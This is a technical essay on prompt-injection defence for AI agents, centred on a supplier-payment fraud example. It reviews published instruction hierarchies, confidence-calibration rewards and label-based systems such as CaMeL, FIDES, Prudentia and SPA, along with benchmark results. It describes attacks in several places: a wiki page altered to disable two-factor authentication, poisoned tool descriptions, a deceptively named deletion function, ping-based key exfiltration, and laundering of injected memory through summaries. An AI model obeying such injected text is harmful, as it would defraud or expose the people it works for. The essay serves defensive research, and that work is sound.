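OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version has five levels of authority for instructions. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then guidelines, which context is enough to override. Tool output, quoted text, file attachments and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information.

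A user can explicitly delegate authority to a tool's output, for example by asking the agent to follow the steps on a company web page. Users can also delegate implicitly. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally wants it to follow the instructions in the project's own files. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the clarification about implicit authority to October 2025. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. It should ask about instructions that the user may have intended but that could do serious harm. In other cases, it should make its best guess and tell the user what it assumed.

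Explicit delegation also has limits. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the new security procedures posted on the company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page to include steps that turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should point out that these steps are suspicious and ask the user to confirm them.

Tool descriptions are a harder case. OpenAI says that a system or developer message lists the available tools with their documentation, and that instructions in the plain text of such messages are candidates for the model to follow. Taken literally, this could give a poisoned description the authority of the company that built the agent. OpenAI treats quoted text and data formats such as JSON as untrusted, so the application could avoid the problem by putting the description in one of those forms.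 The developer would then need to give the description authority over how calls are formatted, so that the model could still use the tool.

OpenAI updated the document again in August 2026. The release notes mention clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises but no change to the rules on tool output.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) assigns authority to people and organisations instead of message types. Claude takes instructions from its "principals", which are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users of those products. Claude generally trusts them in that order, but the hierarchy is not strict, because users have some protections that operators cannot remove. Tool results, search results and shared documents are "conversational inputs". If Claude delegates work to another copy of itself, the copy's reply is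 also a conversational input, so it has no authority over the Claude that asked for it.

Anthropic treats a source's reliability separately from its authority to instruct Claude. It says Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of poor-quality websites. Trusting the tool resembles Burge's default right to believe, while scepticism about the websites resembles Hume's demand for evidence. Anthropic also says Claude should treat instructions in any such input as information, and should consider the fact that an email contains instructions when deciding what to do. A calculator's reliability therefore gives it no right to direct Claude, and an email that tells the agent not to call the old office can still be evidence of fraud.

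### Whether the rules separate truth from authority

Both companies give tool output no authority by default, but Anthropic distinguishes more clearly between following the output and believing it. OpenAI uses the word "trust" for both. In a passage about whether to follow a web page's instructions, it advises that a random page "should not be trusted at all". That is sensible for instructions but too strict for facts, since an unfamiliar page may be right about a museum's opening hours. Elsewhere OpenAI writes that content without authority "should be ignored", and the surrounding text makes clear that it means instructions. A company that copies only the short version into its own prompt could still confuse its agent, and a weather tool would be useless to an agent that ignored factual statements too.

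OpenAI gives more guidance about actions. Before calling a tool, the model should consider whether to trust the tool and whoever is on the other end, because even a reputable tool can send data or money to the wrong place. It should also prefer reversible steps and take special care with spending. This guidance would help the payment agent when an email gives only a new account number and no instruction, because the agent would have reason to question the recipient even if its payment tool is reliable. Under Anthropic's closest rule, Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. The same reasoning applies to an email in a supplier's name.

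OpenAI also recommends that developers tell the model enough about each tool for it to judge how far to trust the tool. For the payment agent, the company using it could write in the prompt that the finance department confirms every registry entry by phone and that anyone can send email to the mailbox. The agent then learns how reliable each source is from a party with the knowledge and authority to tell it. But if the clerk has stopped making those calls, the prompt will make the agent too confident in the registry.

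### From written rules to behaviour

Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, usually written for behaviour up to three months ahead. It gives several reasons why OpenAI's models fall short of the Spec. Training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. For example, a model that has learned to resist orders on web pages because it recognises the web page format might still follow an order in a calendar entry.

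Anthropic's June card reports, based partly on a new benchmark, that Sonnet 5 was more robust to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks using poisoned descriptions also succeeded far less often against Sonnet 5 than against Sonnet 4.5. But *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* cites several evaluations in which commercial models followed the instruction hierarchy unreliably, sometimes giving too much weight to a lower-ranking request.

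A success rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it is. If an attacker could send 100 different messages, each with an independent 0.4% chance of success (the rate Shaikh and Montaruli found for Claude Fable 5), the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

A model that resists one message will probably resist a similar one, so repeating a failed attack helps an attacker less than it would if attempts were independent. But attackers can learn from failures, and those who adapt their text to a particular defence have repeatedly beaten defences that depend on the model alone. To interpret a developer's figure, a reader therefore needs to know how many attempts each attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt, which other safeguards were running, and how often the model still completed harmless tasks.

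### Confidence after a search and after a calculation

A model that obeys only the right people can still believe false results, and one sign of this is overconfidence in wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tool's effect on confidence depends on the type of tool. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, factual questions with a search tool and mathematics problems with a code interpreter. They compared three versions: one without tools, one prompted to use the tool, and one trained to use it by reinforcement learning.

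For each set of questions, they took those that all three versions got wrong and averaged the confidence each version had stated. A lower figure is better, since every answer was wrong:

| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | With the tool, by prompting | With the tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
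| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search raised the model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1% after training, but it also made the model more confident in the answers it still got wrong. The code interpreter lowered the model's confidence in its wrong answers, but the model was still badly calibrated, stating 87% confidence in them.

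Xuan and colleagues think the difference comes from feedback. A faulty program often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The agent may then become more confident just because it searched. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of feedback. The two tools came with different subjects and training methods, so some of the contrast may come from the difference between recalling facts and solving problems. The explanation fits Yang and colleagues' results, in which agents accepted plausible falsehoods from search more often than from code. It also suggests that code helps less when an executor returns a wrong number without an error message, because the agent gets no warning.

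### Rewarding accuracy and confidence together

Ordinary reinforcement learning for search agents rewards correct answers and ignores how confident the agent was, so it gives an agent no reason to admit doubt. Xuan and colleagues made the agent state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer and included q in the reward. Their first formula builds on the Brier score:

reward = c − λ(q − c)²

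Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets the weight given to confidence. An agent with probability p of being right earns the most, on average, by stating q = p.

Setting λ to 1, as an earlier method does, lets an agent do nearly as well on hard questions by giving up and admitting that its answer is wrong as by trying to answer correctly. An answer given with zero confidence then earns 0 whether it is right or wrong. An agent that has a chance p of being right and states that confidence honestly earns p − λp(1 − p) on average, which is p² when λ is 1. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0 to 10% therefore earns only 0.01, compared with 0.07 when λ is 1/3.

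Their second formula, the margin-separated reward, is meant to close this loophole:

- A correct answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²).
- A wrong answer earns −β₂q².

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how strongly confidence affects the reward for right and wrong answers. The reward is now at least 1 for a correct answer and at most 0 for a wrong one.

Xuan and colleagues trained three small models on factual questions with a search engine that covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They then tested the models on 1,000 questions from a different collection, SimpleQA-verified. Each cell gives accuracy, then expected calibration error:

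| Model | Correctness only | Brier, λ = 1 | Brier, λ = 1/3 | Margin-separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8%, 0.610 | 21.2%, 0.027 | 35.8%, 0.203 | 36.6%, 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7%, 0.441 | 24.4%, 0.050 | 40.5%, 0.177 | 40.9%, 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2%, 0.287 | 33.1%, 0.036 | 40.1%, 0.127 | 41.8%, 0.106 |

With λ at 1, calibration was nearly perfect but accuracy fell sharply, as expected from the loophole. The margin-separated reward cut calibration error by 63% to 69% and left accuracy about the same. The models' confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For the 3B model, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 0.702 to 0.763. Scaling down the original model's confidence would not have changed that figure.

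The margin-separated reward is less novel than it looks, because when both constants equal β, it is the Brier reward with λ = β/(1 + β), multiplied by 1 + β. At β = 1/2, it is 1.5 times the λ = 1/3 reward. If the constants differ, the agent no longer earns the most by stating its true confidence. When β₂ is twice β₁, for example, an agent that is 50% sure earns the most by stating 33%. The main lesson is probably that the reward should give confidence less weight than correctness. The small differences between the last two columns are weak evidence for one formula over the other.

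The improvement carried over to live web search, where accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. With a code interpreter, calibration error on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems fell only from 0.692 to 0.573. All the models had 3 to 7 billion parameters and gave short, easily marked answers, so larger agents with longer tasks may behave differently.

### Rewarding reliance in both directions

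These rewards concern the agent's confidence in its own answer. A developer who wants the agent to judge its tools also has to decide what to reward when a tool's result is true and when it is false. With p as the probability that a result is true, different rewards lead to very different behaviour:

| What the agent earns | Behaviour that earns the most |
|---|---|
| 1 for accepting a true result, otherwise 0 | Accept everything |
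| 1 for rejecting a false result, otherwise 0 | Reject everything |
| 1 for accepting a true result or rejecting a false one, otherwise 0 | Accept if p is above 0.5 |
| 200 for paying a genuine account, −50,000 for paying a thief, 0 for holding | Pay if p is above 0.996 |

The first reward produces the gullible hearer that Fricker objected to. The second produces an agent more suspicious than even Hume recommended. The third teaches the agent to use evidence, but to require far too little of it for large payments.

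The fourth uses the company's real stakes, but it would be hard to learn from. About 1 in 177 accounts confirmed by the registry is still fraudulent, so a batch of 100 such cases has a 57% chance of containing no fraud. In those batches, an agent that always pays earns the most. The threshold would also be wrong for any invoice with different stakes.

A better design might reward belief and action separately. The developer prepares two versions of each task, one with a true tool result and one with a false result. The agent states the probability that the result is true, then accepts the result, rejects it or checks it. The developer grades the probability with a Brier score, where lower is better, and separately rewards the outcome, minus a small penalty for any check. An agent that always states 100% or always states 0% gets an average Brier score of 0.5, and one that always states 50%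 gets 0.25. To score below 0.25, the agent has to tell true results from false ones. The host can then compare the stated probability with the threshold for the payment being considered.

The evidence that such rewards improve models' beliefs is encouraging, but the evidence that they improve models' actions is weak. Xuan and colleagues show that a reward can train small models to state more accurate confidence after a search, but their search engine never returned planted falsehoods. Yang and colleagues' reward for correct answers did cover false results, but it helped only one of three models and did not require a stated probability.

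The mix of training examples also matters, because the agent may learn how common false results are as well as how to recognise them. Suppose a warning sign is ten times as likely to appear with a false result as with a true one. If half the results in training are false, a result with the sign has a 91% chance of being false. If only 1% are false in real use, the chance is about 9%. An agent that kept its training habits in real use would reject many true results, so developers should either match the real mix in training or tell the agent how common errors are in each setting.

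Even a well-designed reward can't teach an agent to tell a genuine email from a forgery with the same text. At best, more training will teach it what share of such emails are forged. The training examples therefore need to include something that differs between genuine and forged emails, such as the host's record of which mail server sent each message.

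## Tracking where data came from to limit what it can do

A host that knows which mail server sent a message can pass that fact to the model and can also act on it directly. Under information-flow control, the host labels data by origin or secrecy, carries the labels through each computation, and blocks actions that the labels do not permit. Training makes a model less likely to obey a thief, but the result of a label check does not depend on how persuasive the thief's email is, because the check uses only the text's origin.

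### Labels and the rule for consequential calls

The idea predates language models by decades, and the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published its standard mathematical form in 1976. In the simplest version there are two integrity labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), where U marks data that an outsider could have influenced. They form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the label for data made from both:

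T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

A summary of nine company memos and one stranger's email is therefore untrusted.

Labels can also name people. An integrity label can list everyone who might have written the data, and the join of two labels combines their lists. A confidentiality label can list everyone allowed to read the data, and the join keeps only the names on both lists. If Ana and Ben are allowed to read a contract, and Ben and Carla an invoice, only Ben is allowed to read a summary of the two.

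Costa and colleagues state two rules that use these labels. The first covers consequential calls, such as sending money. The host permits one only if

(label of the decision to call) ⊔ (labels of all the arguments) = T

The second covers calls that send data out, which the host permits only if every recipient may read that data.

The first rule nearly separates authority from truth. The decision's label records who could have influenced the choice to pay, and the account number's label records who could have supplied the number. But "trusted" means only that no outsider could have interfered, so an account number that a clerk mistyped in the registry is still labelled T.

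### One label for the whole conversation

A model reads the entire conversation before each reply, and nobody can say reliably which parts shaped the reply. The cautious approach is to give the conversation one label, the join of everything in it, and to give each reply the same label. The supplier payment then goes like this:

| Event | Label of the new text | Label of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
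| The user asks the agent to pay the week's invoices | T | T |
| The agent looks up suppliers in the company registry | T | T |
| The agent opens the email with the new account number | U | U |
| The model requests a payment to the new account | U | The host blocks the call |

The host stops the payment without judging whether the email is genuine. It would also stop the payment if the email contained the account number but no instruction. An agent trained only to ignore orders from strangers would fail in that case. The agent can still tell the user about the email, because Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless.

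Unfortunately, the agent now can't pay anyone on its own. If forty invoices arrive in a week and one email gives a new account for payment, the host blocks all forty payments or asks the user to approve each one.

### Two models, one of which never sees the email

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, moves data between them and stores it under names such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model receives the names but not the contents.

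To pay the supplier's invoice, the privileged model first has the controller fetch the email, which becomes `$VAR1`. It then has the quarantined model find the account number in `$VAR1`, and the answer becomes `$VAR2`. It then tells the controller to send the payment to `$VAR2`. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the company's mail to a stranger, that instruction never reaches a model that could carry it out.

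The thief still gets paid, because the plan is exactly what the user asked for but `$VAR2` holds the thief's account number. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with pointing out this flaw. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead.

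Willison called the pattern "pretty bad" in the original post, mainly because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

### CaMeL: following each value through a program

DeepMind's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. As Willison describes it, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python, before it has seen any outside data. For the invoice, the program might be:

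```
email   = get_email(sender="supplier")
account = query_quarantined_llm("Find the account number", email)
send_payment(recipient=account, amount=invoice_amount)
```

CaMeL's interpreter runs the program one step at a time and tracks which variables each variable was derived from. Since `email` came from outside, so did `account`. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the policy for `send_payment`. If the policy requires a recipient from a trusted source, the interpreter stops and asks the user.

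*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) explains that CaMeL's tags, called capabilities, record both a value's origin and who may receive it. A policy can therefore make finer distinctions than T or U, for instance by requiring that an account number come from the registry. But the guarantee depends on somebody writing a correct policy for each tool.

This design also improves privacy. The company that runs the privileged model never sees the emails, and a smaller quarantined model could read them on the user's own machine.

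CaMeL's main restriction is that it fixes the plan in advance. This works for a request to pay a known list of invoices, but not for a request to complete today's items in a to-do app, because the agent has to read the items before it knows which tools to call. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent.

### FIDES: hiding data and revealing a little of it

Costa and colleagues designed their own system, FIDES, to handle more of these tasks. It lets the planning model continue step by step. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the conversation's label. If a field would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES hides it in a variable, and the planner sees the rest. For example, FIDES might hide the body of an email but leave visible the time the server received the email.

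The planner can use hidden data in two ways. It can open a variable, which makes the conversation untrusted from then on. Or it can ask a quarantined model a question and specify the answer's format, which the software enforces as the model writes.

FIDES includes the format in the label on each piece of data. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice from a short list carries a few, and free text can carry anything. One bit is too small to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the planner make consequential tool calls even after seeing an untrusted yes-or-no answer.

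With the forty invoices, the planner could have each email checked for new bank details. For the 39 that don't contain any, it pays the account in the registry, taking the amount from the company's purchase order. For the one that does, it holds the payment and asks the user to phone the supplier. The policy can also vary by argument, requiring a trusted account number but allowing untrusted text in the payment note.

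An attacker can still profit when a strict format limits what they can say. If the planner asks the quarantined model whether the change of account is genuine, the answer is a single bit, but a wrong "yes" could send 50,000 to the thief. Longer formats can also carry suggestions. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a proposal to show a coding agent only a strict description of outside software, with function names of at most 30 characters. Willison suggested `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, which fits the limit and hints at a command that deletes files.

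*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) loosens the quarantine in another way. A sub-agent that has read untrusted data may still call tools, and the labels determine which ones.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection. It has 97 user tasks set in a simulated office workspace, travel service, bank and Slack. Each test hides an attacker's instruction in data the agent reads, then records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Costa and colleagues used a version with 36 attacker goals and an attack in which the attacker knows the agent's tools.

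They compared FIDES with a basic planner that puts every tool result straight into the conversation. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when nobody attacked, and the number of injections that succeeded in separate runs, leaving out cases that AgentDojo had misjudged:

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
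| Basic, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 | 152 |
| FIDES, no label checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 21 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering. With checks off, FIDES completed fewer tasks than the basic planner. The gap was 6.3 points when both used o1, the figure given in the paper's summary, and 23.7 points when both used GPT-4o. The better model, o1, made fewer mistakes with the variables. Both models are now old, so the gap would probably be smaller with current ones.

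The fair way to measure how much security reduces an agent's usefulness is to compare the agent with and without protection. With GPT-4o, protection reduced the share of tasks completed from 84% to 50%.

The zeros follow from the rules if the labels and policies are right, and the benchmark made both easier to get right than they would be in a company. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, but a company has no list of future attacks. They also did not count attacks that altered text without changing what the agent did. Their policies did not check tool arguments, so a thief who supplied only an account number would not be stopped. For its payment tool, a company would need the stricter rule, which also covers arguments.

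Many of the failed tasks were ones the system is designed to block. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the host blocks the transaction. About 44% of the banking tasks were data-dependent, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks. In one case, the agent was asked to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction, and it succeeded by picking a large payment without reading the hidden description. The host allowed the change because the agent had read nothing untrusted.

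### Asking the user less often

The host can ask the user to approve a blocked call instead of failing the task. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons of agents with and without labels should therefore count the approvals that labels make unnecessary, because an unprotected agent in a serious setting already asks before every consequential call. They counted the approvals each agent needed on the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the basic agent needed 48.2 approvals on average, the same agent with labels needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8.

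Prudentia, the paper's own system, adds three things to FIDES. It tells the planner what the policies and labels are. It makes the planner justify opening a variable and list the calls it will make afterwards. It also lets the planner ask the user to endorse a piece of data as trusted, instead of asking for approval of each call. With o3-mini, Prudentia finished 59.1% of tasks without asking the user anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the basic agent. With o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). The approval count covers only completed tasks, so an agent could lower it by failing more often, but the 2.5-point difference in completion is too small to explain the drop.

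On WASP, a benchmark in which agents use imitation GitLab and Reddit sites, injected text diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. It never diverted Prudentia, and Prudentia needed no approvals. The user tasks were easy for this design, though, because an agent can post a comment or upvote a post without reading anything strangers wrote.

Kolluri and colleagues assume that users would stop any harmful call they were asked about. Approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them, makes that doubtful, since people refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. The website Hyrax reports that Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the commands were plainly dangerous, and nobody had reworded them to get past the classifier. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which adaptive attackers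 beat a combination of two model-based defences every time.

A label check works well with a classifier because rewording can get an attack past the classifier but doesn't affect the labels. The classifier is still needed to distinguish harmless commands from dangerous ones. Labels can also cut forty approvals to one, and people seem to give rare questions more thought. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the host improve the question by showing the data's labels and origin, which an attacker cannot alter. For example, "This account number comes from an outside email and differs from the one in the registry" gives a manager more to consider than the digits alone.

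### Data that outlasts the request

An agent that keeps notes between requests can forget where they came from. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, which include an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday. If the stored details have lost the label that identifies their source, the account number looks like part of the agent's own memory.

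Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, stores each value with its label. On Tuesday, the planner sees only a description, such as "payment details from the supplier's invoice", and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker then follows the labels through the plan. If an untrusted value would reach a call that requires a trusted one, the checker rejects the whole plan. The planner gets no second attempt, because it might keep rewording an unsafe plan until it passed, which could benefit an attacker.

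SPA also labels the conditions on which actions depend. Suppose a plan pays an invoice only if an email contains the word "urgent". None of the payment's arguments come from the email, but the sender can decide whether the payment happens, so SPA gives the payment the email's label.

With GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. Successful attacks fell from four of 949 (0.4%) to none. On a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, task completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3% and the attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.2%. For two of the attacks counted in that 0.2%, SPA had rejected the plan, but AgentDojo still recorded a success.

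The labels reduced the share of tasks completed by 24 points and stopped only four more attacks. Planning before reading had already stopped nearly all the others, because AgentDojo's attacks mostly consist of orders, which a planner can't follow if it never reads them. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark hardly tests values that are stored until a later request uses them. Labels catch attacks of this kind that fixed plans miss, including the Tuesday payment.

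An agent can also lose a label by rewriting the text. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes an attacker who plants material on a web page and waits for the agent to summarise it. The agent saves the summary as its own note and signs it. The signature is valid because the agent did write the note. The proposed system therefore records which earlier texts each note came from, and refuses a sensitive call that relies on a note derived from an outside source. In six banking tests with a model set up to be easily fooled, the attack succeeded every time with no defence or with signatures alone, and never with the record of sources. Six tests are few, but they illustrate why a signed summary still needs the labels of its sources.

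### Dangerous combinations of access

Most companies will not rebuild their agents around labelled variables. A cruder method is to check what an agent can read and where it can send data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, all at once. An attacker can then tell the agent to fetch the private data and send it to them. MCP makes this combination easy to create by accident, since users pick tools from different providers and each may seem harmless alone. A single server can also supply all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes where the attacker could see them.

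Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision. The rule amounts to information-flow control with one label per session, and it needs no special software.

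The payment agent has all three properties: it reads strangers' email (A), sees the company's accounts (B) and sends money (C). The company could drop A by letting the agent read mail only from known suppliers, though this fails if a thief has broken into a supplier's mailbox. It could drop C by having the agent prepare payments for a person to send. Dropping B seems to help least, because a thief who wants money doesn't need the company's secrets.

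Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025) that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm even without private data. Meta could answer that a payment tool is itself a sensitive system, so an agent with one also has property B. The rule would then cover this case, but B and C would overlap for almost any tool worth attacking.

Meta also allows an agent to switch properties partway through a session. It might browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta says the rule does not prevent misinformation in the agent's answer. An agent that follows the rule can still wrongly tell the manager that the supplier has changed banks.

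### Where labels fall short

**Policies for agents are hard to write.** A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs because its purpose is fixed, but an agent's purpose changes with each request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that having a language model write the policy brings back the unreliability that policies were meant to remove, and treats translating plain-language wishes into checkable rules as an open research problem. Experts also make mistakes when they write policies. The coding agent Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but ran `ping`, which tests a network connection, without asking. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent ping an address containing a secret key, and looking up that address would send the key to an attacker's server.

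A model's output has to take the labels of everything the model read, so after a few steps most data is untrusted. In Girrens and Wang's tests, the checker rejected about 53% of runs, usually because the plan passed a tool's output to a call that required trusted data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests estimating how much each input affected the output, for example by removing an input and seeing whether the agent's action changes. But an estimate can be wrong, and errors build up. In Ouyang and Hou's simulations, a cut-off of 0.30 for meaningful influence was low enough to catch text the agent had rewritten once, but it had to be lowered to 0.10 to catch text rewritten five times. Costa and colleagues mention a safer variant, in which the system finds the messages that matter and regenerates the reply from those alone, so the new reply can't contain anything from the other messages.

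**Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted text**, such as booking a meeting that an email proposes or following a stranger's installation guide. A fixed format helps with the meeting, since a date and a list of names leave little room for an attack. It doesn't help much with the guide, because the agent has to follow the guide's instructions to do the task.

**The designs differ in whom they trust to describe the tools.** FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia all assume that tool descriptions can be trusted. Suppose the currency converter's description again contains the false rule about a clearing account. The planner reads the rule as trusted text and writes the clearing account into its plan, and the host labels the account number T. The rule about readers offers some protection, since the host can refuse to send unpaid invoices to a provider that isn't allowed to read them, regardless of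 the tool's description. But Kolluri and colleagues let data leave if *either* rule is satisfied, so that a user can deliberately share a private file. Under that design, a poisoned description in a conversation treated as trusted lets the invoices leave too.

The host could label outside tool descriptions U, but then the conversation would be untrusted before the user's task began. SPA has a mode that hides the descriptions from the planner. The planner uses only the user's request to specify the tools it needs, and separate software matches these to the installed ones. The software found no match in about three quarters of runs, and only 14.1% of tasks succeeded even without label checks.

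The checks don't catch a false value from a trusted source. If a clerk copies the thief's number from the email into the registry, and the host labels everything in the registry as trusted, the payment goes through. The host's labels aren't kept when data leaves its own software. The company could extend them by having the registry record the source of each entry, so that a number copied from an email stays untrusted until somebody confirms it.

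**Labels don't protect the agent's judgement.** *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes the integrity of tools, instructions, data flow and judgement. An agent that reviews a scientific paper has to read it, but the author's text should influence the review only through the paper's quality. A label records that the author influenced the review, but not whether that influence came from the paper's quality or from text irrelevant to it.

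**Secrets can leak through the agent's choices.** FIDES stops the agent from copying a secret into a public message, but not from revealing it through its later actions. If the agent visits one web page when a secret digit is odd and another when it is even, someone who sees the visits can learn which it is. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises this gap, arguing that such leaks can be made efficient. Costa and colleagues accept the gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent has read anything secret.

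### When to endorse untrusted data

Endorsement is a deliberate decision to treat data from an untrusted source as trusted. Without it, the company could never pay a supplier that had changed banks, since news of the change has to come from outside. But if the company endorses too much data, the labels no longer show which data can be trusted.

The label records who could have influenced the account number, but the decision to pay also depends on how likely the number is to be right. Endorsement is justified when evidence that the sender could not have influenced makes the number probable enough for that payment. On the earlier figures, an independent registry match justifies endorsing the same number for the smaller invoice but not for the larger one, a distinction that a plain T cannot express.

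This favours narrow endorsements. Girrens and Wang propose labelling individual fields, setting separate requirements for each argument, and raising a label only after an explicit check and for a limited purpose. Kolluri and colleagues propose broader endorsements to save the user's time. In their example, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, and the user answers one question to endorse the email instead of ten to approve the resulting calls. That is sensible if the user wrote the list. But endorsing the supplier's whole email would cover both the account number and the order not to contact the old office. The agent would then treat a stranger's order as the user's own, though the user may have meant only that the number was right.

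Several shortcuts avoid asking the user, and each has a gap:

- A valid signature can support an endorsement, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that it shows origin and not correctness.
- Costa and colleagues mention raising a document's label once a classifier finds no injection in it. This may catch hidden orders, at the cost of the guarantee. It is no use against a false account number, which contains no order to find.
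- Ouyang and Hou's system can replace an attacker's value with one from a trusted record, so the agent would pay the account in the registry. This defeats the thief, but if the supplier really has moved, the money goes to a closed account.

The labels are useful even if the hard cases end with a phone call anyway. Without them, the company could tell the agent to request a call whenever bank details change, and a careful model would usually do so. But the email might persuade the model that somebody already made the call. With labels, the host blocks the payment regardless of what the model believes.

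A more serious objection is that endorsement lets the thief succeed by fooling the person who answers the prompt, who may be tired. The company can make this harder by asking for something a tired person can't supply with a click, such as the name of whoever confirmed the number by phone. It should also set an expiry date on each endorsement, because once the registry stores a number as trusted, the company pays later invoices to that account without asking again. This saves a call every month if the number is the supplier's, but if it is the thief's and nobody phoned to check, the company pays the thief every month and no label shows that anything is wrong.

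## Testing whether an agent's trust is calibrated

Labels limit the damage a misled agent can do, but the company also needs to know how easily its agent is misled and how much time it wastes on checks. Many tests measure only one of these. MCPTox counted successful attacks, so an agent that refused every request would have scored perfectly. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* was fairer because it also measured agents' accuracy when tools returned correct results, but it didn't penalize extra calls.

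### What a fair test needs

Suppose the company tests its payment agent on 1,000 invoices. In 900 of them, the supplier uses its usual account, and all of these are genuine. In the other 100, an email announces a new account, and ten of those emails come from thieves. As before, paying a genuine invoice today earns 200, paying a thief loses 50,000, and a phone call costs 15 and settles the matter. Four simple policies would score as follows:

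| Policy | Total |
|---|---|
| Pay every invoice | −302,000 |
| Hold every invoice | 0 |
| Call about every invoice | 183,000 |
| Call only about changed accounts | 196,500 |

The test needs routine invoices as well as changed accounts. If it covered only the 100 changed accounts, calling every time would be the best policy, so an agent that checks everything would look well calibrated. With routine invoices included, that agent scores below the best, but only by 7%, so the company should count needless calls separately.

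Because the company wrote the test, it can work out the best action for each invoice given the evidence the agent had. It should compare the agent's choice with that action rather than with the outcome, because nine in ten careless payments to new accounts would reach a genuine supplier by chance.

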